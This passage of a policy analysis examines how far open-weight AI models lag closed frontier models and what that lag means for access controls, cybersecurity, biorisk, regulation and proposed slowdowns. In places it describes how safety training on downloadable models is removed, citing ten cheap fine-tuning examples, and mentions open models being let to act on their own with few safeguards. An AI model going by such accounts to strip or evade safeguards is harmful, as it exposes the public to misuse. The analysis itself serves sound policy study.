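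Matsuoka uses his judgement to assign probabilities to five outcomes, including 25 percent to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and 12 percent to a split between geopolitical blocs. A crash would help open models by making chips cheaper to rent, but it would also hurt them because the labs that publish weights would lose their investors.

### What market prices reveal

Investors' reactions to new models might reveal what they expect. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. This suggests that investors see the two kinds of release differently, but we can't infer from this how large they expect the lag to be. The reactions also did not vary meaningfully with how far a model was from the frontier.

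According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in the days when investors reacted to R1, but under 5 percent after Kimi K3. After Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 percent and 17 percent. Investors may have seen Kimi K3 as bad news mainly for other labs that sell similar models. But company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran affected prices in the same few days, so the effect of the release cannot be isolated.

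### What the resolved questions show

On Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores its users' predictions, the question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a deadline of the end of 2026 and resolved as yes about two years early. The 63 forecasters' final prediction was 99 percent, but the answer was already known or nearly known by then, so that figure doesn't show how early they expected it.

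Metaculus resolved only part of a question about a moving frontier. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened in October 2023, and 126 people made forecasts. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the part about 2026, so it counted as neither yes nor no and nobody received a score. It did this before 1 January 2026, so the reason cannot have been a disputed result on the day.

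The yes for 2025 depends heavily on what "frontier" means. On 1 January 2025, the strongest open model, DeepSeek-V3, was ten points behind the closed o1 on Epoch's index, so open models were near the frontier only in a loose sense. A year later the gap had narrowed slightly, to about eight points, and a forecaster could not have told from the gap alone whether this counted as "frontier". The term "open-source" is a second difficulty, because most leading downloadable models don't meet the strict definition.

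GPT-4 was an easier target because it was nearly fixed, but OpenAI released several versions with different scores, so someone had to decide which one counted.

Naming a benchmark and a number removes this kind of doubt but can make a question pointless. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves yes if the gap is at most 7 points at the end of 2026. In August 2025, eight traders put the chance at 49 percent. Commenters had already noticed that scores were approaching the maximum, where strong models all do about equally well. In CAISI's tests of May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on this benchmark and about eight months behind overall. The market could therefore resolve yes while open models remained well behind overall.

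Experts also misread carefully checked questions. Murphy and colleagues left out the results of a question on AI in school classrooms because panelists had understood it in opposing ways.

### A question for 2030

The wording below is a proposal, not a published question. It uses Epoch AI's index because Epoch publishes every model's release date, accessibility and score, so anyone could repeat the calculation.

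*On average over the twelve month-ends of 2030, how many months will the best open-weight model be behind the closed frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

- A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights without individual approval, whatever the licence.
- A closed model counts from the day when the general public in at least one country can use it. Models for selected partners do not count.
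- At each month-end, the organiser takes the open-weight model with the highest score, finds the first day on which a closed model with an equal or higher score was available, and counts from that day to the month-end. If no closed model has reached the score, the lag is zero.
- All scores come from the index as it stands on 31 March 2031. This leaves time to test late releases and puts every model on the same scale.
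- If Epoch no longer publishes the index, the main Artificial Analysis index replaces it. If that has also ended, a panel chosen in advance estimates the lag, and its median estimate is the answer.

Forecasters would give a middle estimate and a range they are 80 percent sure of. Averaging over the year keeps one well-timed release from deciding the result. Measuring the lag in months keeps the result from depending on the index's units, though it still depends on which tests Epoch includes. If those tests remain mostly public, the measured lag will probably be shorter than the lag on private tests.

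Counting to each month-end also means that the lag keeps growing if releases stop. If the last strong open model came out at the end of 2028 with a lag of four months, the average lag for 2030 would be 22.5 months under this question but still four under Carlini's rules. A lag of 22.5 months could also mean that developers were still publishing but had fallen far behind. To distinguish the two cases, a companion question could ask whether anyone will publish an open-weight model during 2030 that scores higher than every earlier one.

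## How much time access controls buy

The lag between closed frontier models and open-weight models limits how long access controls are useful. Their benefit depends on whether defenders finish preparing before anyone can download a comparable model.

### How closed developers limit misuse

Closed developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. They also monitor use, suspend accounts and can withdraw a model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary against such limits on open models, accepts that the two companies' access restrictions and filters measurably lower several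 kinds of risk.

Access controls can fail while a model is still closed. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* notes that the report was unverified and that Anthropic was investigating. If it was true, at least one group besides the vetted users had access to the model's capabilities before any open model came close to matching them.

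Most of the controls work only on the developer's own servers. AISI explains that developers can't apply monitoring, classifiers or bans to every copy once the weights are public. Users can also remove trained refusals. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most users would not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework together.

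A more durable safeguard is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such models resisted later tampering far better than models with safeguards added after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. But a model trained this way can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The open developer also has to choose to filter the data, which a closed developer can't do for it.

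### The adaptation-window argument

Some proposals for preventing AI-assisted attacks aim to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and requiring safeguards. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this gets harder every year, because a capability that may at first require a world-class computing cluster can often be achieved on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

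Toner compares controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Governments can track large stocks of uranium and the few plants that enrich it. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, governments would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability likewise become more intrusive and less effective as the cost of reaching that level falls.

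She therefore recommends using the adaptation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for a capability before it spreads. Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Governments could help operators of power grids and hospitals improve their security, plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

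*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argued that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses.

The window can be longer than the lag if defenders start early. Suppose that tests reveal a coming capability F months before the first closed model with that capability goes on sale, and that open models are L months behind. The window is then

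W = F + L

If open models lag the frontier by four months, three months of warning give defenders seven months to prepare. Delaying open releases by three months would also give them seven months, but it would keep a useful model from everyone else during the delay. Toner supports both methods, within limits, and considers the current practice of keeping frontier models closed for months valuable.

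She also warns that the window may be too short or the necessary changes too hard to make. New techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would end the window without any new release. Her argument covers misuse by people, not the risk that developers lose control of an AI system.

### When another month of lag matters

An access control gives defenders enough time if the window is longer than the defence takes. The table is illustrative and assumes that defenders start on the day the capability appears in a closed model, with no earlier warning.

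| Time the defence takes | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Ready 1 month early | Ready 4 months early | Ready 7 months early |
| 6 months | 2 months late | Ready 1 month early | Ready 4 months early |
| 12 months | 8 months late | 5 months late | 2 months late |

With a four-month lag, only the three-month defence is ready in time. Lengthening the lag to seven months makes the six-month defence ready too, but the twelve-month defence is still late, even with a ten-month lag.

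Nobody knows exactly how long a defence will take, which makes the threshold less sharp. Suppose the defence is equally likely to take any time between three and nine months. The chance that it is ready in time is 17 percent with a lag of four months, 67 percent with seven and 100 percent with ten. Each extra month of lag adds about 17 percentage points between three and nine months, and nothing outside that range.

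Getting defenses ready sooner can help even if they are still late. If attackers do roughly the same damage every month, cutting the delay from eight months to five prevents three months of damage. A shorter delay helps much less if the main fear is one devastating attack soon after the capability becomes downloadable.

The penetration fraction can't replace the lag in this calculation, because the same fraction can occur with a lag of four months or seven.

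### Defending software

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. The lag it measured for most of 2025 was long enough to put in place a defence that takes six months, but the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months may not be. AISI concludes that defenders have only a short time to prepare, and it repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI in defence.

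Mozilla's Firefox team shows how much a well-staffed team can do with early access. It found 22 security flaws with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed them in Firefox 148. The team then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found in that first trial. In April 2026, the team fixed 423 security flaws in total, compared with 31 a year earlier, according to *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026).

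Buntz describes nearly all of the 271 flaws as less serious and notes that only three received their own CVE, a public identifier for a software flaw. But the number of CVEs is weak evidence of their severity. Mozilla used to group memory-safety flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

Mozilla thinks defenders can now win "decisively". An attacker could always spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw, while the defender had to find them all. If a model can find flaws with little effort, the defender can fix them before an attacker gets there. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mozilla's success partly to better models and partly to its own improved methods for steering them and filtering out false leads, so a team without those methods will need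 longer to get similar results.

A fix also has to reach users before it can protect them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) showed that an open-weight model could exploit Firefox flaws after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. Software makers can shorten this delay themselves. Braun and Kerschbaumer report that Firefox has released updates on a faster cycle since September.

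Other software is much harder to protect. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI to favour defenders of new software, but many older products have no security team, and some, commonly internet-connected devices, can't receive updates at all. Even a long lag wouldn't let anyone fix those devices. The experts in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect two to three years between attackers starting to automate and defenders seeing gains from AI. If they are right, a lag of 4 to 7 months covers only a small part of the time defenders as a whole need.

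Access controls therefore protect only the organisations that can prepare within the lag. Suppose half of all organisations can prepare in three months, 30 percent in six and 20 percent in twelve. A four-month lag protects 50 percent of them and a seven-month lag protects 80 percent, but extending the lag to ten months protects no more.

Preparation time also depends on who gets early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected organisations strong models for finding and fixing flaws. jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that the programmes did a lot of good, but both became paid products after their initial funding. A company outside the programmes benefits when its software suppliers fix their products, but it can't use the same models to check software it wrote itself. Its preparation time for that software may start only when a comparable model goes on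 general sale.

Open developers can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks is enough to warn the makers of a few important programs, but it would not change any result in the table above. With a lag of four and a half months, even the six-month defence would be six weeks late, and a two-week delay would not close that gap.

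The window can also close at different times for different skills. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on finding known flaws, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. These figures come from Z.ai's announcement, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws. If independent tests confirmed the pattern, open models would be closer to the frontier in finding flaws, the skill defenders need most, than in building working attacks, which only attackers need outside testing.

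### Biological risk

The best numbers on biology come from a 2025 opinion survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59 percent had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate. Both groups then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability, and for scenarios with protective measures.

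| Scenario | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both protective measures | 0.4% |

One measure was a requirement that frontier models stay proprietary, combined with safeguards against jailbreaking. The other was a legal requirement in major economies that companies making synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability had added, or about nine tenths. The 0.4 percent figure reflects both measures, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from keeping weights closed.

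Screening works whichever AI model a customer has used, but closed weights help only until someone publishes a comparable model. The 0.4 percent figure therefore applies only if the requirement holds for every frontier developer. If an open model reached the same capability a few months later, most of the protection would have to come from screening.

Closed weights could still gain time for screening. But passing a law, setting up the checks and getting companies to comply could easily take more than a year. A defence that takes twelve months is late at every lag in the earlier table, so governments would have to start well before the capability appears.

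The experts in the survey would not have given them that warning. Most expected AI to reach the listed capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Toner also thought the window had already opened for models that can help novices create known pathogens.

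Test scores don't directly measure laboratory skill. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 language models helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The models helped less than forecasters had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial is the best evidence against a large effect from those models, but we can infer little from it about the much stronger models of late 2026.

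Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that hands-on skill is such a strong barrier and think safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed that AI's contribution is hard to measure, but still favoured several layers of defence, including access controls and screening. This seems sensible, because screening is useful even if the forecasts of AI's effect turn out far too high.

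### Objections to restriction

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face needed one to contain the July 2026 attack after a closed model's safeguards hindered its response. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, which makes them less dependent on a few suppliers. eWeek reports that Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 flaws the company found in 269 open-source projects. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

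An open release therefore ends the window, but it also gives every defender with the hardware a better tool. Which effect is larger depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that openness lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers' capabilities. The Firefox team could probably keep up, but the owner of an old device that can't receive updates gains nothing from a better tool for finding its flaws. Giving defenders a model before its general release helps with both problems if the vetted group is large enough.

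Restricting access could also move use to places that are harder to monitor. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects people who lose access to turn to informal channels and providers outside Western rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools.

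Both examples show that people evade bans, but neither involves a ban on open weights. Someone who runs an open model at home is already unmonitored, so restricting open models can't make their use less visible. Gomes's argument is stronger for customers who use open models through a hosting company that keeps records and can refuse service. If they moved to a less careful host abroad, that oversight would be lost. He thinks subsidised access to monitored alternatives would keep more of these customers where their use can be monitored.

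The dispute over how much risk an open model adds is about what to compare it with. If criminals can already do the same thing with a search engine or an older open model, one more release adds little danger. In August 2025, AI Frontiers argued that there was little evidence that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk, and that governments should restrict them only on strong evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had likewise found that research on AI and biology was early and often speculative.

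This objection has since weakened for hacking. AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking capability in April 2026. The objection is still serious for biology, since the only laboratory trial found that models helped less than expected.

The comparison can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Each developer may reasonably say that its new model adds little to the open models already available, yet if five successive releases each raise a risk by 10 percent, the total rise is 61 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one can also mislead, because the closed one comes with monitoring that the open one lacks.

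The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* objects instead that keeping models from spreading relies on a single barrier. Once that barrier fails, everyone is exposed at the same time, whereas defences spread across society can fail one by one. The essay warns that governments that neglect such defences may later feel forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions. Toner agrees that permanent restriction is weak, but thinks many supporters of open models stop there, even though showing that a restriction won't work does nothing to prevent the attack it was meant to stop.

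The two camps are closer on testing. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a rule requiring frontier developers, open or closed, to get outside evaluations before release and share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI. Defenders would then learn of dangerous capabilities earlier and have more time to prepare, even if open models stay only four months behind closed ones.

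## How much of AI development and use rules can reach

A rule's coverage is the part of relevant AI development or use that it reaches. If a rule requires testing before release, for example, defenders get warning only about models whose developers must comply. For a closed model, a single rule can cover almost everything, because the same company usually trains the model, runs it and deals with the customers. An open-weight model, by contrast, may have a developer in one country, hosting companies in several others, and users who run it on their own machines without dealing with any company.

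### Developers, hosts and users

| The rule applies to | What it can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Tests, safeguards and reports before release | Developers abroad or below the law's thresholds, and whatever users do after downloading |
| Hosting companies | Customer checks, records, filters, refusal of service | Private servers and hosts abroad |
| Users | Penalties for harmful use | Users whom nobody can identify |

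Developers of open-weight models have the most control over them before release, because afterwards they usually can't monitor users or fix copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues explain that a closed developer can correct a flaw for every customer at once, whereas a corrected open model helps only those who choose to install it.

Laws against fraud and hacking apply whatever model the offender used, but police can enforce them only if they can find the offender. Gomes points out that the EU's revised product liability rules also make those who put a modified model into use liable for it. This gives a company with assets to lose a reason to be careful, but it does little to deter an anonymous attacker.

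### Which open-weight developers the laws cover

| Rule | Main threshold | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations in training | Lighter duties below the threshold, full duties above it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Same as closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as closed models |
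| US federal testing framework (voluntary) | State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Exempt |

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, so a non-commercial licence isn't enough.

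The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Above that level, developers of both open and closed models must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. Özcan and colleagues report that it therefore encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

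The Act has much less effect on people who modify a model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give them a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under 20 cents, undid a model's safety training. The most dangerous modifications therefore fall far below the threshold. The experiment also worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, but OpenAI can withdraw that service.

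California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue threshold.

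California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations currently leaves out the Chinese developers that lead among open-weight models. According to ChinaTalk, the largest training run behind a Chinese model released by October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. If Chinese training runs grew fivefold a year, as the world's largest runs have, they would reach California's threshold about a year later. Even then, California would find it hard to enforce its law against a company with no business in the state.

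Revenue thresholds also tend to favour open developers, because models that anyone can host bring in little revenue for their developers. Alibaba, Amazon and Meta earn far more than $500 million, but a start-up that gives away its best model may stay below that threshold while adding more to the open frontier than any of them.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, has a different objection to compute thresholds. As training runs grow, a threshold set at today's frontier covers more and more ordinary models, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. Some thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly at the frontier. He would regulate companies instead of models, starting with a voluntary scheme in which private bodies certify a developer's practices and the developer gets protection from lawsuits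 over customers' misuse. Such a scheme could cover all of a company's models, open and closed, but a Chinese lab would have little reason to join unless American courts could otherwise make it pay damages.

### The federal framework and the White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which AI companies submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the programme's framework covers only closed-source models. Officials also told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering adding open-weight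 models. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. By 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A voluntary framework would have been a poor way to reach Chinese labs anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The government can still test these models without the developer's help, as CAISI did when it downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But it can test them only after the weights are public, so the results come too late to give defenders a head start.

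The White House also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord applies to companies, so these controls could also cover the open-weight models some of them publish. The Chinese labs have not signed, and neither have Amazon, Thinking Machines or Mistral.

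### When blocked users switch to open models

If a rule stops people from misusing closed models, some of them may misuse open ones instead. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate.

Suppose that all the harmful use in question takes place on closed models, and that a rule for their providers blocks a fraction e of it. A fraction s of the blocked users switch to open models, which can do a fraction p of their tasks. The harm that returns is e × s × p, so the net reduction is

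e − esp = e(1 − sp)

The table shows the net reduction if the rule blocks 90 percent of harmful use.

| Share of tasks open models can do (p) | All blocked users switch (s = 1) | 30 percent switch (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 83% |
| 50% | 45% | 77% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |

Each rise of 10 percentage points in p removes nine points of protection if everyone switches, but less than three if 30 percent do. The loss of protection from more capable open models is therefore proportional to the share of people who switch.

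In this formula, p is a share of tasks, whereas the penetration fraction compares the lengths of tasks that models can complete, so the two can differ widely. Suppose harmful tasks take a skilled person between one minute and 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours), with equally many tasks in each of the nine doublings of length. If the best closed model can do all of these tasks and the best open model can do those up to half as long, the penetration fraction is 50 percent. But the open model misses only the last doubling, so it can do eight ninths of the tasks, or 89 percent. If all blocked users switched, the rule would then reduce harm by only 10 percent. If only the longest harmful tasks mattered, p could instead be close to zero.

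There is little data on switching from closed to open models, and Gomes gives no rate for the evasion he expects. Ordinary customers seem slow to switch, since Nagle and Yue found that they used open models much less than closed ones with similar prices and scores. People who have lost access to closed models may switch faster. Hugging Face, for example, switched to an open model in the middle of the July attack.

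An average over all users can also mislead. Suppose that 80 percent of blocked users are casual and a tenth of them switch, while the other 20 percent are determined and all switch. Overall, 28 percent of blocked users switch. But if the determined users would cause 80 percent of the harm, 82 percent of the harmful activity moves. With p at 50 percent, the net reduction is then 53 percent, not the 77 percent implied by the average.

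A rule for hosting companies could recover part of the loss. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power. Many others would need a host. If half of those who switch use a hosting company, and the hosts stop 80 percent of their harmful use, the net reduction in the table's worst case would rise from 9 to 41 percent.

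The formula also leaves out people who already use open models. If they account for half of all harmful use, a rule that blocks 90 percent of harmful use on closed models can reduce the total by at most 45 percent, even if nobody switches.

### Slowing closed developers but not open ones

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that the leading developers slow down, but not halt. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models safer. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

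How much time an agreement to halt frontier development would gain depends partly on developers outside it. Suppose open developers are L months behind when the frontier stops. If they progress independently, they catch up after about L months. If a share d of their pace comes from distilling or copying closed models, and they lose that share, they need L/(1 − d) months, which is twice the current lag when d is one half.

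If the frontier slows to a fraction f of its former pace instead of stopping, the part of open developers' progress that depends on it slows equally. They then catch up after

t = L / ((1 − d)(1 − f))

The table gives the result in months. These figures are illustrations too.

| Lag now | Share of open developers' pace that depends on closed models | Frontier halted | Frontier at half its former pace |
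|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 4 | 8 |
| 4 months | Half | 8 | 16 |
| 8 months | None | 8 | 16 |
| 8 months | Half | 16 | 32 |

The same reasoning applies to Amodei's extra year. Suppose closed developers are 12 months from a critical capability and slow to half speed, so they need 24. Open developers with a four-month lag and no dependence on closed models would reach it after 16 months. The agreement would then delay the capability's first appearance anywhere by four months instead of 12. But if half of the open developers' pace depends on closed models, they catch up with the slowed frontier after 16 months and then have nobody ahead to follow. They therefore continue at half speed, like the closed developers, and the capability is still delayed by the full 12 months.

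These calculations may overstate how quickly open developers would slow down. After a halt, they could keep distilling the existing closed models until their own models matched them.

The best available estimate of this dependence covers Chinese labs in general, including their closed models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts these labs six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Besides distillation and copying, following closely lets them buy similar training data more cheaply or steal secrets. If the estimate is right and the frontier stopped advancing, they would take about twice as long to catch up as their current lag suggests.

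ChinaTalk also expects limits on American labs' computing power to shorten their lead by less than one might think. If each halving of a leader's compute sets it back about two and a half months, as assumed earlier, one halving would reduce a lead of six or seven months to about four.

If American labs instead held back each new model for another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. *America First*, an essay on American AI policy, likewise argues that pacing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere, though it relies on one researcher's rough estimate. But delaying releases would not slow progress inside the labs, so it would do little to reduce the risk of developers losing control of their own models.

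A halt could also lengthen the adaptation window for capabilities that closed models already have. With a four-month lag, a capability that appeared on the day of the halt would be downloadable after four months if open developers' progress didn't depend on closed models, and after eight if half their pace did. A defence that takes six months would be ready in time only in the second case.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

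Many smaller developers expect a slowdown to protect the leading labs. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He thinks the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let the company with the strongest model dominate the market (*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, money and customers.

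Other opponents expect China to overtake the United States. Trump wrote that only China was happy about fears of AI going rogue.

These objections make different assumptions about whom a freeze would cover. A freeze can lock in the leaders' advantage only if it also stops the developers behind them, while China can overtake the leaders only if the freeze doesn't cover Chinese labs. Both could happen under an American law that bound small American firms but not Chinese labs. But a freeze on only the few leading closed labs would help Bellamy's institute catch up.

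Amodei wants to keep China from taking the lead by restricting its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would slow both the progress China makes independently and the progress that relies on American models. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need China's agreement to regulate its own labs.

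Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, instead favours negotiating a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both countries can ensure that people keep control of the most advanced AI. Because most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, such an agreement would cover much more of the open-weight frontier than an American law could. It would still not cover Mistral or Bellamy's institute, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

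The leading American companies also have a commercial interest in a slowdown. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the proposal to a wish to keep their market dominance, and points out that the same companies are adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. Perplexity, an American AI company, told NPR that such requests deserve scepticism. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow development. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The companies' interest is a good reason to have someone else set the terms, but it doesn't show that the risks are exaggerated. In a July letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated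 AI development, according to a summary on Willison's weblog.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how far AI could speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits.

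The Straits Times reports that Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison. A mandatory review could still have the same effect as a ban on an open model that fails it, because the developer can't make up for weak safeguards by monitoring users later.

People who worry mainly about open models may also fear a slowdown, because it would delay AI systems able to defend the world. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* adds that if a closed model is hard to control in 2027, an equally capable open model could be available a year later to people who run it with few safeguards or deliberately let it act on its own. This warning is strongest against a slowdown that leaves open developers free, and weaker if those developers depend heavily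 on closed models, since they would slow down too.

### Controls outside the model

People who download a model still need chips or a host to run it, and some kinds of harm also require physical materials. Governments can control access to all of these even when the weights are public.

Chip controls limit the training of new models and how many copies people can run. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* credits export controls with helping democratic countries keep a large lead in computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate from the same document that Huawei's total computing power would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These percentages understate the computing power available to Chinese labs, which also use smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad.

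Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States was tightening its controls. The controls therefore didn't stop the gap from shrinking, but it might have shrunk even more without them. However, CAISI measured a much larger gap of six to eight months in 2026.

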